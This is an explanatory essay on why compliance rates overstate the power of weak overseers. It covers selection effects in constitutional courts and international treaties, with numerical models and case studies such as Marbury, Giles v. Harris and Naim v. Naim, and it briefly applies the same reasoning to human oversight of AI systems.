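# Why observed compliance overstates the power of weak overseers

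## What does a compliance rate say about an overseer's power?

An overseer is a party with authority to check the conduct of another party, the overseen. For example, a constitutional court oversees the government whose laws it reviews, and a factory inspectorate oversees the firms on its list. People often judge how well such an arrangement works by its compliance rate, which is the share of the overseer's orders that the overseen obeyed. A high rate is sometimes a sign of the overseer's power.

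A weak overseer, however, cannot itself compel obedience. It relies on the overseen to cooperate, or on third parties, such as voters and other officials, who can punish disobedience. It therefore has a reason not to issue orders that it expects the overseen to defy. If it holds those orders back, most of the orders on record will be ones that were likely to be obeyed from the start, and the compliance rate will overstate its power. This distortion is a selection effect, which arises when the cases observed are not a random sample of the cases that matter.

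Political scientists have studied this problem mainly in courts and treaties, but it also arises in human oversight of AI. Such oversight is people's ability to approve, refuse, interrupt, correct or shut down what an AI system does. People choose when to step in, so the system's compliance rate covers only the occasions when they did.

### Courts as the standard example

Alexander Hamilton gave the classic account of judicial weakness in *The Federalist 78*, a May 1788 essay defending the proposed Constitution of the United States. He wrote that the executive holds the sword and the legislature commands the purse, while the judiciary has no influence over either. The judiciary has "neither force nor will, but merely judgment", and it needs the executive's help even to give its judgments effect. A court that rules against a government must therefore rely on that government's own officials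 to carry out the ruling.

Opponents of the Constitution objected to letting judges keep their posts during good behaviour, which in practice can mean for life. Hamilton answered that the judiciary needed this protection because it was so weak. He thought its weakness also put it in constant danger of being "overpowered, awed or influenced" by the other branches. A compliance record will include a ruling that the government overpowered the court by ignoring, but not one that the judges were too awed to make.

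Modern constitutional courts are in much the same position. In *The Politics of Constitutional Review in Germany* (2005), Vanberg distinguishes announcing a decision from implementing it, and notes that implementation often requires the cooperation of the institution whose act the court struck down. When judges void a statute, for example, the legislature usually writes the replacement.

Courts still have some power over agencies that disobey them. The Regulatory Review's *Achieving Agency Compliance* (2017) describes research by the legal scholar Nicholas Parrillo on what happens when US federal agencies disobey judges. A judge can hold an agency or official in contempt, a formal finding of disobedience that may carry a fine or imprisonment. Parrillo found that sanctions are rare. In one case a trial court held the Attorney General in contempt for refusing to name FBI informants, but the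 appeal court reversed the finding and told the trial court to try something milder. Even a contempt finding without a penalty has some effect, which Parrillo calls a "shaming power", because agency officials belong to a community with a strong norm of obeying court orders.

Spriggs (1997), in *Explaining federal bureaucratic compliance with supreme court opinions*, found that federal agencies generally comply with the US Supreme Court, though they sometimes respond in self-interested ways. This could mean that agencies would obey the Court on any matter within its jurisdiction, or that the Court seldom asks them to do anything they would refuse. Deciding between these explanations requires evidence beyond the orders themselves.

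### Orders issued and cases that called for one

Suppose a ministry unlawfully closes twenty newspapers in one year and all twenty publishers sue. These are the eligible cases, meaning all the occasions on which the overseer, here a court, had grounds to act, whether or not it did. The court orders the ministry to let ten of the papers reopen and postpones the other ten hearings until after an election. Postponing them is a form of avoidance, which means declining, delaying or narrowing a decision the overseer had grounds to make.

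Compliance means obeying an order, and the ministry complies with eight of the ten, a compliance rate of 80 percent. It openly refuses to carry out another. This is defiance, a deliberate refusal to obey, which can also be disguised. The last order fails through incapacity, since the paper stays shut because the ministry has already scrapped its presses and cannot replace them.

Some facts in this example would not appear in the court's files. The ministry had already decided to reopen three of the eight papers before the court ruled. It also let one of the ten publishers still waiting for a hearing go back to print, because the ministry's lawyers expected to lose once the election was over.

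| What happened | Papers | Place in the compliance rate | Did the ministry change course because of the court? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry obeys an order it would otherwise have had no reason to follow | 5 | Obeyed | Yes |
| Ministry obeys, having already decided to reopen the paper | 3 | Obeyed | No |
| Ministry refuses to obey | 1 | Not obeyed | No |
| Ministry cannot obey | 1 | Not obeyed | No |
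| Court postpones, paper stays shut | 9 | None | No |
| Court postpones, ministry reopens the paper for fear of a ruling | 1 | None | Yes |

Effective constraint is the share of eligible cases in which the overseen party changes course because of the overseer. Here it is six out of twenty, or 30 percent. Most of the gap between the 80 percent compliance rate and this figure comes from the nine papers that stayed shut without an order, and some comes from the three that would have reopened anyway. The paper that reopened for fear of a ruling narrows the gap, because the compliance rate doesn't count the court's effect there. Hamilton likewise expected legislators to moderate unjust bills when they foresaw trouble from the courts.

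Nobody who studies a real court has such a table. The number of eligible cases is uncertain because people with a good claim may never bring it. Staton and Moore (2010), in a draft of *Judicial Power in Domestic and International Politics*, quote the political scientist Beth Simmons's point that where courts lack independence, people who expect a lawsuit to be futile may never sue.

It can also be hard to tell whether an overseen body has obeyed. In August 1995 the German Federal Constitutional Court voided a Bavarian rule that required a crucifix in every public elementary classroom. As Vanberg recounts, the Bavarian parliament passed a new rule that December. Every classroom still displays a cross under the new rule, but the principal has to look for a compromise if parents object for genuine reasons of belief. A researcher would record compliance if the test were whether the legislature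 revised the law, but something close to defiance if the test were whether the crosses came down. In an American example from the same book, the US Supreme Court struck down the one-house legislative veto in 1983, which had let a single chamber of Congress cancel an agency's decision without passing a law. Congress removed such vetoes from a number of statutes, but it also passed more than 200 new statutes containing legislative vetoes between 1983 and 1992.

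Classification errors can also make a court look weaker than it is. *Rational Remedies* (2019), a study of how judges try to get states to meet their international obligations, argues that judges sometimes word orders loosely because they do not know exactly how a state should make the required change. Loose wording leaves room for local knowledge but weakens the pressure to comply, so an unfulfilled order does not necessarily mean the court is weak. Kapiszewski and Taylor (2013), in *Compliance*, treat measurement and explanation as separate tasks, each with its own problems of inference, and recommend using several methods together. Better classification would make compliance rates more accurate, but the rates would still omit the ten postponed hearings.

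### Power as a claim about what would have happened otherwise

Effective constraint is the better measure because of what the word "power" means. In a 1957 definition quoted in Who Rules America's *Studying power*, the political scientist Robert Dahl wrote that A has power over B to the extent that A can "get B to do something that B would not otherwise do". Measuring power in this sense requires an estimate of what B would have done if the overseer had been absent or silent. A compliance rate contains no such estimate. It compares only what the overseen did with what the order said, so a ministry that reopens a newspaper against its will looks the same as one that had meant to reopen it all along.

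In the published version of their essay (2011), Staton and Moore define a powerful court as one that is both autonomous and effective. Its decisions reflect the judges' sincere view of the law, and the state obeys them even when it would rather not. A court without autonomy may look effective because it is doing what others want, or because it is so cautious that the result is the same. Staton and Moore therefore call it "fallacious" to infer power from compliance alone, and they say scholars in the field generally understand this. They add that leaving compliance out would be just as bad, since the state may ignore a court that rules sincerely. On their account, a compliance rate covers only one of the two parts of judicial power, and when they wrote, nobody had systematic data for comparing courts on either.

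Treaty scholars faced the same problem earlier. Research in the 1990s reported that states mostly keep the treaties they sign, with little enforcement, and concluded that the remaining non-compliance called for better management more than for penalties. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted most of the description but rejected the policy conclusion, arguing that compliance rates are often high because of how states write the treaties. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, restates the problem in terms of evidence. We cannot tell from compliance data whether a treaty changed states' behavior or whether they signed it because it required little beyond what they were going to do anyway. The depth of a demand is how far an order or rule requires the overseen party to depart from what it would have done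 anyway, and a compliance rate gives shallow and deep demands the same weight.

For both treaties and weak courts, the recorded cases are selected in a way that favours obedience, but different parties do the selecting. The states being overseen can decline to sign a treaty, while a weak court, as the overseer, decides which orders to give.

There is some disagreement about how broadly to define power. *Rethinking Supreme Court power in the study of judicial impact* (2021) distinguishes power from impact, treating the exercise of power as only one way a court can have an impact. A court can also have one where no direct relation of power exists. The newspaper that reopened because the ministry feared a ruling may be an example. It still counts as effective constraint, since the court was the reason the ministry changed course, and that is the relevant fact for someone who wants to know whether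 oversight works.

### The argument in four premises

The central argument runs as follows.

1. The overseer has some choice over when to issue an order and how much to demand in it.
2. It can predict, though imperfectly, which orders the overseen would defy.
3. Defiance costs it something.
4. It therefore withholds or softens the orders most likely to meet with defiance.

If all this holds, the issued orders are easier to obey, on average, than orders covering every eligible case would have been. Leaving out the cases least likely to end in compliance raises the average for the rest, even though compliance becomes no more likely in any of them. Softening an order does raise the chance of compliance in a single case, because a government is more likely to accept an order that requires half as much.

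How much choice a court has over its orders depends largely on institutional rules, which vary from court to court. Staton and Moore suggest that judges who must hear every case assigned to them have considerably less room for strategy than judges who choose from far more cases than they could hear. They consider the question understudied. Compliance rates probably overstate a court's power less when its docket is compulsory, though such a court may still decide how much to ask for.

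The evidence suggests that judges can foresee defiance only in part. *Efficacious judging on apex courts* (Epstein and Knight, 2018) argues that judges have to anticipate how governments will react if they want their decisions to be respected, and that they often lack the information to do it well. In 1993 the Russian president Boris Yeltsin, angry that the constitutional court could check him, suspended it, and the justices did not return to work for almost two years. The selection effect depends on how much a court can foresee. A court with perfect foresight and a strong dislike of defiance would never issue an order that the government would defy, so its record would show no defiance however little power it had. A court with no foresight could not tell risky orders from safe ones, and the selection effect would vanish.

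How much defiance hurts a court is also an empirical question. Epstein and Knight have taught seminars attended by judges from many countries, and they report that these judges were most interested in how to issue decisions that outsiders would obey while building their court's legitimacy. This evidence is informal, but it comes from working judges. Policymakers who defy a clear ruling also draw attention to how little the court can do about it. This harm need not always decide how judges rule, since judges in a country that regularly impeaches them may worry less about an ignored ruling than about impeachment.

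The argument depends most on the claim that overseers hold back, which is also empirical and the hardest to establish. Overseers don't necessarily hold back because they foresee defiance and expect it to harm them. A judge may expect both and still rule against the government out of duty. Restraint doesn't prove fear, either. Epstein and Knight describe an older theory, also Dahl's, that the policy views dominant on the US Supreme Court are never for long out of line with those of the lawmaking majority. Such a court would issue few unwelcome orders and nearly all of them would be obeyed, because the judges and the politicians agreed. Epstein and Knight object that courts overturn the laws of sitting governments too often for the theory to be right. Still, agreement could explain part of any good compliance record, and so could judges' sincere belief that the law permits what the government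 did. To show that fear of defiance affects rulings, researchers would have to find judges deciding differently as the risk of defiance changes, while the law and the judges' own opinions stay the same.

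## How can a weaker overseer have the better record?

A small model shows that a court whose government would obey it in far fewer cases can match or beat a strong court's compliance rate. Selection can therefore distort the ranking of courts, although it could also inflate every court's rate and still leave the stronger ones ahead.

### Ruling only when obedience is likely enough

Suppose a court has grounds to rule against the government in 100 cases. For each case it knows p, the chance that the government would obey an order. An obeyed order is worth 1 to the court, a defied order costs it L, and staying silent is worth nothing. The expected value of issuing an order is

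p − (1 − p) × L,

which is zero or more when p is at least L/(1 + L). If defiance hurts as much as obedience helps (L = 1), the cutoff is 0.5, and the court rules whenever the government is at least as likely to obey as to defy. If defiance hurts four times as much (L = 4), the cutoff is 0.8. The arithmetic is the same for any overseer that can choose its moments, including a person supervising an AI system.

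If p for a strong court runs evenly from 0.5 to 1 across the 100 cases and L = 1, the court rules in all of them. The average p is 0.75, so the government obeys about 75 orders. For a weak court, p runs evenly from 0, where the government is certain to refuse, to 1. With the same L, this court rules only in the 50 cases above the cutoff. The average p in those cases is also 0.75, so the compliance rate is the same 75 percent, but the government obeys only 37.5 orders on average.

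A weak court probably has more to lose from defiance, though, because it cannot deter further refusals by punishing the first. If L is 4 for this court, it rules in 20 cases. The government obeys 18 of those orders on average, and the compliance rate rises to 90 percent.

| Court | Range of p | Orders issued | Compliance rate | Orders obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, L = 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 100 | 75% | 75 |
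| Weak, ruling in every case | 0 to 1 | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Weak, L = 1 | 0 to 1 | 50 | 75% | 37.5 |
| Weak, L = 4 | 0 to 1 | 20 | 90% | 18 |
| Weak, L = 9 | 0 to 1 | 10 | 95% | 9.5 |

For both courts, the chances of obedience are spread evenly up to 1, so the average above the cutoff is halfway between the cutoff and 1, however many cases fall below it. A strong court with L = 4 would also have a 90 percent rate, but on 40 orders rather than 20. The rate therefore depends on how much a court minds defiance, and hardly at all on how often the government would obey it. As L grows, the weak court's rate approaches 100 percent and its number of obeyed orders approaches zero.

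A weaker court can also have a lower compliance rate than the strong court. Suppose its p runs only from 0 to 0.8, so that no order is certain to be obeyed. With L = 1, it rules in 37 or 38 of the 100 cases and has a compliance rate of 65 percent, below the strong court's 75 percent. Selection still raises its rate, which would have been 40 percent if it had ruled in all 100 cases. To match the strong court, a weak court needs some cases in which obedience is nearly certain, or enough fear of defiance to skip the doubtful ones.

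The 18 obeyed orders alone don't show how much the overseer constrained the government. As with the newspapers, the government may have planned to do some of what was ordered anyway, and in some of the 80 missing cases it may have behaved better because it feared a ruling. A researcher can put bounds on what orders in those cases would have achieved, but cannot observe it.

### Costly silence and poor forecasts

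In the model, every case is equally important and independent of the others, and judges feel no duty to rule. The court also loses nothing by staying silent, though real courts often do. Suppose the court loses 1 for each case it avoids, perhaps because lawyers and litigants complain. With L still at 4, the weak court's cutoff falls from 0.8 to 0.6. It now rules in 40 cases and the government obeys 32 orders, which is more than before, but the compliance rate drops from 90 to 80 percent.

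The other strong assumption is that the court knows p. With the weak court (L = 1), the government would obey half the orders if the court issued all 100. If the court could foresee each outcome with certainty, it would issue only the 50 orders the government would obey, and its compliance rate would be 100 percent, 50 points above the rate across all eligible cases. If it knows only the chances, as in the table, its rate is 75 percent and the distortion is 25 points.

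If half of the court's forecasts are no better than random numbers, and the court can't tell which half, it still rules in about 50 cases, but the government obeys only about 31 of the orders. The compliance rate is then 62.5 percent, and the distortion shrinks to 12.5 points. Bad forecasting therefore adds more defiance to the record and makes it more representative.

This holds only as long as the court keeps issuing orders. With L = 4 and the same unreliable forecasts, the court should be at most 75 percent confident that the government will obey, even when its forecast puts the chance at 100 percent. That is below its cutoff, so a court that accounted for the unreliability of its forecasts would issue no orders and have no compliance rate. A court that took its forecasts at face value would still issue 20 orders, and the government would obey about 14 of them.

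### Asking for less

So far the court has had to choose between a full order and none. It could also issue a narrow remedy, an order that requires less than the legal finding would support. The overseer can therefore select by leaving a case out or by taking it and demanding less.

Suppose the weak court with L = 4 now asks for half of what the law supports in the 80 cases where it stayed silent, and the government obeys nine in ten of these orders. The government then obeys 90 of the court's 100 orders, 18 full and 72 half, so the compliance rate is still 90 percent. If a half order counts as half a full one, the court has obtained the equivalent of 54 full orders, three times what it got when it stayed silent in those cases but still well below the strong court's 75.

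If a court avoids cases, a researcher who compares the number of lawsuits with the number of rulings will find a gap. If it shrinks its demands instead, there is no gap, and the researcher has to compare each order with the legal finding behind it, which takes much longer and needs legal judgment. The two forms also differ in how much the court gives up. In this example, the half orders achieve slightly more than the 50 obeyed orders the weak court would have got by demanding everything every time, so a modest demand may be the best use of a small amount of power.

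A demand can be so modest, however, that meeting it requires no change in behavior. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, gives the extreme example of the international whaling treaties, which for most of their history set total catch quotas at roughly what the whaling industry wanted to catch. Compliance was nearly perfect, but the treaties changed almost nothing. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, note that the whale population crashed anyway because the quotas were too high. Raustiala also cites later evidence that the Soviet Union had systematically falsified its catch data, so some of the reported compliance was false.

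Raustiala contrasts the whaling quotas with motorway speed limits, which most drivers exceed but which still seem to slow traffic. Governments decide how demanding the rules of international law will be, so he concludes that they largely determine their own compliance levels.

### The managerial school

The best-known debate about selection and compliance concerns these self-chosen treaty rules. In the 1990s, one group of scholars concluded that treaties need management more than penalties, and their critics named them the managerial school.

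Chayes and Chayes, two of its leading members, are more cautious than the label suggests. They think nobody can verify the general level of compliance, because there is no sensible way to count it. Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and it is unclear how to weigh the two invasions against the three respected borders. They therefore treat a general propensity to comply as a working assumption, and defend it as useful to people who want to improve compliance.

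They give three reasons for finding it plausible. Weighing the pros and cons of every obligation again takes a lot of work, so officials tend to follow the established rule. States also sign only what they have agreed to, usually after long negotiations that reflect and partly shape their interests. Finally, governments feel some obligation to obey the law, and the care they take over treaty wording suggests that they expect it to bind them.

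Chayes and Chayes attribute most breaches to ambiguous wording, lack of capacity, and the time that large social and economic changes take, rather than to defiance. Four years after the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, was signed, only about half the member states had fully complied with the requirement to report their use of one group of these chemicals. Most of the states that failed to report were developing countries, which mostly could not produce the figures without technical help. Threatening such a government with sanctions would not have produced the data. The school therefore recommends assistance, better procedures for settling disputes, and more openness about what each state is doing.

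Their second reason for expecting compliance also describes selection, since states that sign only treaties that suit them will mostly comply with those treaties. The school's critics accept this fact but draw the opposite conclusion from it.

### An orchestra that chooses easy pieces

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) explain the critics' lesson with a story about school orchestras. A school board member who favours budget cuts wants to know whether they have harmed music teaching. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras have lost 75 percent of their rehearsals, and fifteen in a rival district that has made no cuts. She counts few mistakes in either district and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money.

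She has overlooked the programme. An orchestra with little time to rehearse can avoid embarrassment by playing Haydn instead of Mahler, so she can't learn much about the cuts from her count until she allows for the difficulty of the music. Downs and colleagues argue that states also choose their treaties from an enormous range of possible ones, and rarely spend years negotiating an agreement they expect to be broken all the time. A treaty's difficulty is its depth, which Downs and colleagues would ideally measure as the share of the benefits of perfect cooperation that the treaty captures. Since nobody knows what perfect cooperation would yield, they compare the treaty's terms with conditions at signing or with the earlier trend.

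They then use a model of tariffs to show why depth and punishment go together. Without a treaty, two states would each charge a 100 percent tariff. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more by cheating while the other keeps to the deal. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma. If one state cheats, the other abandons the treaty for a set number of periods.

Let b be what a state gains from the treaty in each period, and t the extra profit from cheating for one period. Downs and colleagues assume that a benefit loses 5 percent of its value for each period a state waits for it. A state that cheats therefore loses 0.95b + 0.9025b, or about 1.85b, if it is punished for two periods, and 19b if it is punished forever. The treaty holds only if this loss is at least t.

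Deeper cuts increase both b and t, but t grows faster. In the paper's example, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent needs two periods of punishment to sustain it, and even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut deeper than 37.19 percent. The exact figures depend on the example's payoffs, but the reasoning does not. If states cannot or will not punish each other for long, they will do best to sign a shallow treaty and keep it. Compliance will then be high and punishment rare, and an observer may conclude that punishment was unnecessary.

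Whether this describes real treaties depends on how often states are tempted to cheat. Some agreements solve coordination problems, in which no party gains by breaking a rule that the others follow. *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Downs, 1998) gives the example of rules for bank transfers between countries. States would keep such rules without any threat of punishment. Downs and colleagues admit that their argument "fizzles" if most important regulation is of this kind. They also admit that this is very hard to find out directly, because a state's true payoffs can't be observed.

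### Are treaties without enforcement shallow?

So they looked at depth instead. If enforcement were irrelevant, many treaties should have made states change course sharply without it, but they found few such treaties. The first US-Soviet agreement on strategic arms, in 1972, froze the number of land-based missile launchers at its existing level. Its successor, SALT II, required real cuts in launchers and bombers but allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent, roughly what both sides were already planning.

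The arms treaties from the end of the Cold War are harder for Downs and colleagues to explain. One of these, START, cut strategic warheads by about 40 percent without any provision for enforcement. They concede that deep agreements of this kind exist, but suggest that START may be shallower than it looks, because its depth is measured against the behaviour of a Soviet system that had since collapsed. That is reasonable in this case, but because the baseline is always an estimate, the same argument could be used to dismiss almost any deep treaty that states kept without being forced to.

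Violations offer another way to test the argument, and Downs and colleagues expect selection to distort them less than it distorts the treaties themselves. States may sign few deep treaties without enforcement, but those few should produce a disproportionate share of the violations. Their main example is the naval treaty that the leading powers negotiated in Washington in the early 1920s, which they describe as both the most ambitious arms control agreement ever and the one with the most compliance problems. Ambiguity explains some disputes under the treaty, but it can hardly explain why Japan's cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20 percent. Two American aircraft carriers also came close to 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000.

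Downs later reported a more systematic test, in which he and two colleagues scored 50 environmental agreements that the United States had signed for depth and strength of enforcement. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or provided only for non-binding arbitration, and ten named specific sanctions, fines or domestic enforcement. The two scores were strongly correlated (0.74). But the team measured depth by how much behaviour had changed since the signing, not by how much the treaty demanded, and Downs calls this measure crude. The correlation could mean that states add penalties to their more demanding treaties, as the theory predicts, or that penalties make treaties work better. Something else may also have changed behaviour in the meantime.

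Oil pollution by tankers is a clearer comparison because the rule changed while the problem stayed the same. Between 1954 and 1978 an international regime limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but discharges ran from three to thirty times the legal limit. The regime then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, and compliance was almost perfect even though the tanks were expensive and took up cargo space. Port states could now turn away or detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, and a day's detention cost the operator about $20,000.

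Both sides claim the tanker case, since the new rule also made violations easier to see. The tanker rule and the whaling quotas produced nearly the same compliance rate, even though tanker owners had to buy equipment they didn't want while whalers could catch about as much as they wanted. Compliance rates alone don't show this difference, so one also has to look at what each rule demanded.

### Shallow agreements as a first step

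The managerial school's best reply accepts that states ask for less when they doubt that others will comply. Chayes and Chayes had made the same point three years before the critique appeared. They write that the result may be a looser agreement, which activists often dismiss as the lowest common denominator. But they think such an agreement can also be the start of more serious attention to the problem, with demands increasing as the parties gain experience.

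Their example is the ozone regime. The Vienna Convention of 1985 asked states only to cooperate on research and policy, within their means. Two years later the Montreal Protocol called for a 50 percent cut in the main ozone-destroying chemicals by 2000, and in 1990 the parties agreed to phase them out by the same date. A researcher judging the regime by its 1985 text would have seen that states could easily comply and concluded that the regime was weak. That conclusion might have been right for 1985 but a poor guide to the stricter rules that followed.

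The critics doubt that even the Protocol was deep. Downs and colleagues cite researchers who argue that it codified cuts polluters were already prepared to make, and they note that most of the reductions came before states ratified it. They also describe a case in which the first step did not lead to further progress. The plan to protect the Mediterranean won general agreement by leaving out any meaningful restriction on dumping, and pollution then increased. When trade rules became much stricter in the 1990s, by contrast, member states also gave the new World Trade Organization a stronger procedure for authorising retaliation.

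The critics themselves concede that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for international cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. A treaty can therefore become easier to keep even if no one has gained power. If the price of a substitute chemical falls, for example, industry barely notices a ban it would once have resisted, and the later treaty's deeper terms make the change it caused look larger than it was.

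A court that issues narrow remedies could make the same defence. It may be asking for little now to get the government used to obeying, and plan to ask for more later. A single modest order fits this plan, but it also fits the court simply backing down. To tell the two apart, a researcher would need to follow the court's orders over several years and check whether its demands grew, whether the government kept obeying, and whether obedience had become easier for other reasons.

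## What do courts do instead of issuing an order that may be defied?

A court that expects the government to resist can refuse to hear the case, decide it without addressing the question that risks defiance, or rule against the government but require little of it. *Analyzing Avoidance* (Delaney 2016) sorts these techniques by the stage of a case at which a court uses them. The compliance record contains no order if the court avoids conflict at the start of a case, and only a mild one if it does so at the end.

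American judges have used such techniques since the early republic. *The Supreme Court Under Threat*, by the law professors Curtis Bradley and Neil Siegel, lists the US Supreme Court's tools of self-protection as avoidance, delay, narrow rulings, strategic dicta (remarks in an opinion that are not needed to decide the case) and rhetorical appeals. The classic example is *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), in which Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that Thomas Jefferson's administration was unlawfully withholding a justice of the peace's commission, then held that the Court had no jurisdiction to order its delivery. This let Marshall criticise the government without giving it an order to disobey. Bradley and Siegel defend this attention to politics but concede that it can compromise a court's legal reasoning.

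### Keeping a case off the docket

Many top courts choose most of the cases they hear. Epstein and Knight report that the US Supreme Court accepts fewer than 1 percent of the petitions it receives, and the Canadian Supreme Court fewer than 20 percent. The German constitutional court reviews only about 1 percent of the constitutional complaints that reach it, although the conventional view is that European constitutional courts have no such choice. Most refusals probably have nothing to do with fear of defiance, since many petitions raise no question that a top court needs to settle. This makes the refusals that are motivated by fear hard to find among thousands of routine ones.

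The US Supreme Court rarely explains why it declines to hear a case. In December 2015, days after a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California, it declined to hear a challenge to an Illinois city's ban on assault weapons. Delaney notes that outsiders could not tell whether the justices found the moment politically awkward or were unsure what the Constitution required. Other cities could not tell whether they had permission to regulate guns or only a short reprieve.

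Judges sometimes say openly that they are avoiding conflict. In December 1995, during a parliamentary election campaign, the Russian constitutional court refused to consider a petition against the rule that shut out parties with less than 5 percent of the vote. Judge Boris Ebzeev later explained that the court "should not be itching for a political fight". Yeltsin had suspended the court in 1993. After it returned, Epstein and Knight write, it gave far less of its docket to federalism and the separation of powers, which had got it into trouble, and far more to cases that could make it popular. Its compliance rates before and after the suspension would therefore cover different kinds of dispute, and a rise would not show that the court had become stronger.

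A court can also use its docket to seek out controversy. Johnson (2023) argues that choosing its own questions makes the US Supreme Court more political and divided. Johnson calls these effects "active vices", in reply to Bickel's "passive virtues", a well-known defence of judicial avoidance. The justices seem more polarised in the cases they choose to decide than on the shadow docket, where they issue orders without full argument. Docket control therefore does not guarantee that most of a court's orders will be easy to obey. A court confident of obedience may pick the disputes in which it can change the most.

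### Ruling that a dispute is not fit for a court

A court that keeps turning down a pressing question may look weak or afraid. It can instead take the case and then dismiss it as unfit for a court to decide, under rules known as justiciability. Standing requires the person who sues to have a personal stake in the dispute. Ripeness requires the dispute to have developed far enough for a court to resolve it. Mootness ends a case that no longer matters to the parties. In *DeFunis v. Odegaard* (1974), for example, the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a law school's racial preferences because the rejected applicant, whom a lower court had ordered the school to admit, was about to graduate. Justice William Brennan dissented and accused the majority of sidestepping a difficult case.

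These three doctrines only postpone a ruling, because someone else can bring the same question back. The political question doctrine, under which a court leaves a matter to the elected branches, is harder to reverse. Delaney notes that the US Supreme Court struggles to reclaim an area once it has given it up under this doctrine. The doctrine can remove a whole class of disputes from the compliance record, whereas a finding that one plaintiff lacked standing removes a single case.

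According to Epstein and Knight, American judges applying the political question doctrine may consider whether they could enforce a ruling and how it would affect the courts' legitimacy. Expected defiance can therefore be a legal reason not to rule. Aharon Barak, a former president of the Israeli Supreme Court, accepts that some disputes belong outside the courts but thinks a court should not abdicate its role because it fears tension with the other branches.

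The justiciability doctrines also have legal content, so a judge may apply them without fearing defiance. *Hollingsworth v. Perry* (2013) shows how hard it can be to tell whether fear played a part. A trial judge had struck down California's ban on same-sex marriage, and the ban's sponsors defended it after state officials declined to. The US Supreme Court held that the sponsors had no standing to appeal. Delaney considers the case ideal for avoidance, given how divided the country was, but notes that the standing question was complex enough to obscure any such motive. The dismissal also left the trial judge's order in force, and same-sex couples in California began to marry again. When a top court declines to decide the merits, a lower court's order can therefore remain in force, and a researcher who follows only the top court will miss the compliance with that order.

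### A smaller ground or a later date

A judge who has to decide a case can still avoid its constitutional question by reading a statute narrowly. In the 1950s the US State Department refused passports to people it suspected of communism. In *Kent v. Dulles* (1958), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had not given the department this power, and left open whether Congress could do so. The department had to change its practice, and the ruling would count as a real order in any compliance record. But Congress could have reversed the result with a new statute, so the Court demanded less than it would have by declaring the policy unconstitutional.

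The European Court of Human Rights does something similar with its margin of appreciation, the latitude it allows states in applying European Convention rights. When the judges decide that a state has stayed within its margin, they find no violation and order nothing. Compliance records therefore omit the case, although a stricter court might have ruled against the state.

Courts also delay their rulings. Epstein and Knight recount that the US Supreme Court, the German constitutional court and the British House of Lords issued no major ruling on their governments' responses to the attacks of September 11, 2001 until 2004 or 2005. Australia's High Court waited until 2007. Some of this delay was probably ordinary, because cases take time to reach a top court. Whatever the cause, a delay can push a ruling to a time when the government is more willing to obey. A government that had a 30 percent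 chance of obeying an order in 2002 might obey one in 2005. The record would then show an obeyed order but omit the three years in which the government did as it liked.

### Mississippi, Alabama and Virginia

Three US Supreme Court cases show how differently judges can explain a refusal to act. In 1867 Mississippi asked the Court to stop President Andrew Johnson from enforcing the Reconstruction Acts, which placed most of the defeated South under military government. Chief Justice Salmon Chase refused to let the state file its suit. His main legal reason was that enforcing the acts required the President's judgment, which a court could not control.

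Chase then considered what would happen if the Court issued the order anyway. If the President refused to obey, Chase wrote, the Court was "without power to enforce its process". If he obeyed, the House of Representatives might impeach him for failing to carry out the law, and Chase asked whether the Court would then have to stop the Senate from trying him. The second danger was probably more realistic, since Johnson himself had vetoed the Reconstruction Acts. Obedience was as much of a problem for the Court as defiance, because Congress could punish both the President and the Court.

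*Mississippi v. Johnson* is a doubtful addition to the Court's eligible cases, because the Court had no grounds to issue the order if Chase was right about the law. *Giles v. Harris* (1903) is much harder to exclude. Jackson Giles, a Black citizen of Montgomery, Alabama, sued on behalf of more than 5,000 others in his county. He alleged that registrars had refused to register them to vote because of their race, under a state constitution designed to produce this result. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes assumed for the sake of argument that the allegations were true, and the Court still refused to help.

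Holmes gave two reasons for refusing the order. First, if the whole registration system was a fraud, as Giles claimed, the Court could not cure it by adding names to the fraudulent list. Second, if the white population intended to keep Black citizens from voting, putting a name on a list would not stop them. Unless the Court was ready to supervise Alabama's elections through its own officers, an order would give Giles only "an empty form". Holmes told him to seek relief from the state or the political branches of the federal government. Three justices dissented.

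Federal officers arrived only after the Voting Rights Act of 1965 allowed the government to send examiners to register voters. If the Court had ordered Alabama to register everyone in Giles's suit and the state had refused, the record would show defiance. The Court issued no such order, so the record shows none, but in both cases the Court would have placed no effective constraint on Alabama. Holmes thought the order would be useless, which is enough to keep a judge from issuing one, and he did not write that defiance would damage the Court.

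In *Naim v. Naim*, Virginia's highest court upheld the annulment of a marriage between a white and a Chinese spouse under a state law that banned interracial marriage. The losing party had a right to appeal, so the Supreme Court could not simply decline the case. The appeal arrived in 1955, soon after the Court ruled against segregated public schools in *Brown v. Board of Education*. Delaney recounts that Justice Felix Frankfurter worried about "thwarting or seriously handicapping" the enforcement of *Brown*.

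The Court sent the case back to Virginia in a two-sentence order calling for a fuller record. The Virginia judges replied that state procedure gave them no way to reopen the case and that they stood by their decision. In 1956 the Supreme Court dismissed the appeal, saying it did not properly present a federal question. Virginia's ban lasted until the Court struck it down in *Loving v. Virginia* in 1967.

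A researcher would have trouble scoring *Naim*. The Court's only demand concerned the record of the case, and Virginia did not meet it. The researcher could call this defiance or a genuine lack of procedure, but neither label would reflect the fact that the ban on interracial marriage stayed in force. The model in the previous section also treated each case separately, whereas Frankfurter feared that a ruling on marriage would make people less willing to obey a ruling on schools. A court may therefore withhold an order that the government would probably obey, if the resentment it causes would make a more important order fail.

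### Bickel's passive virtues

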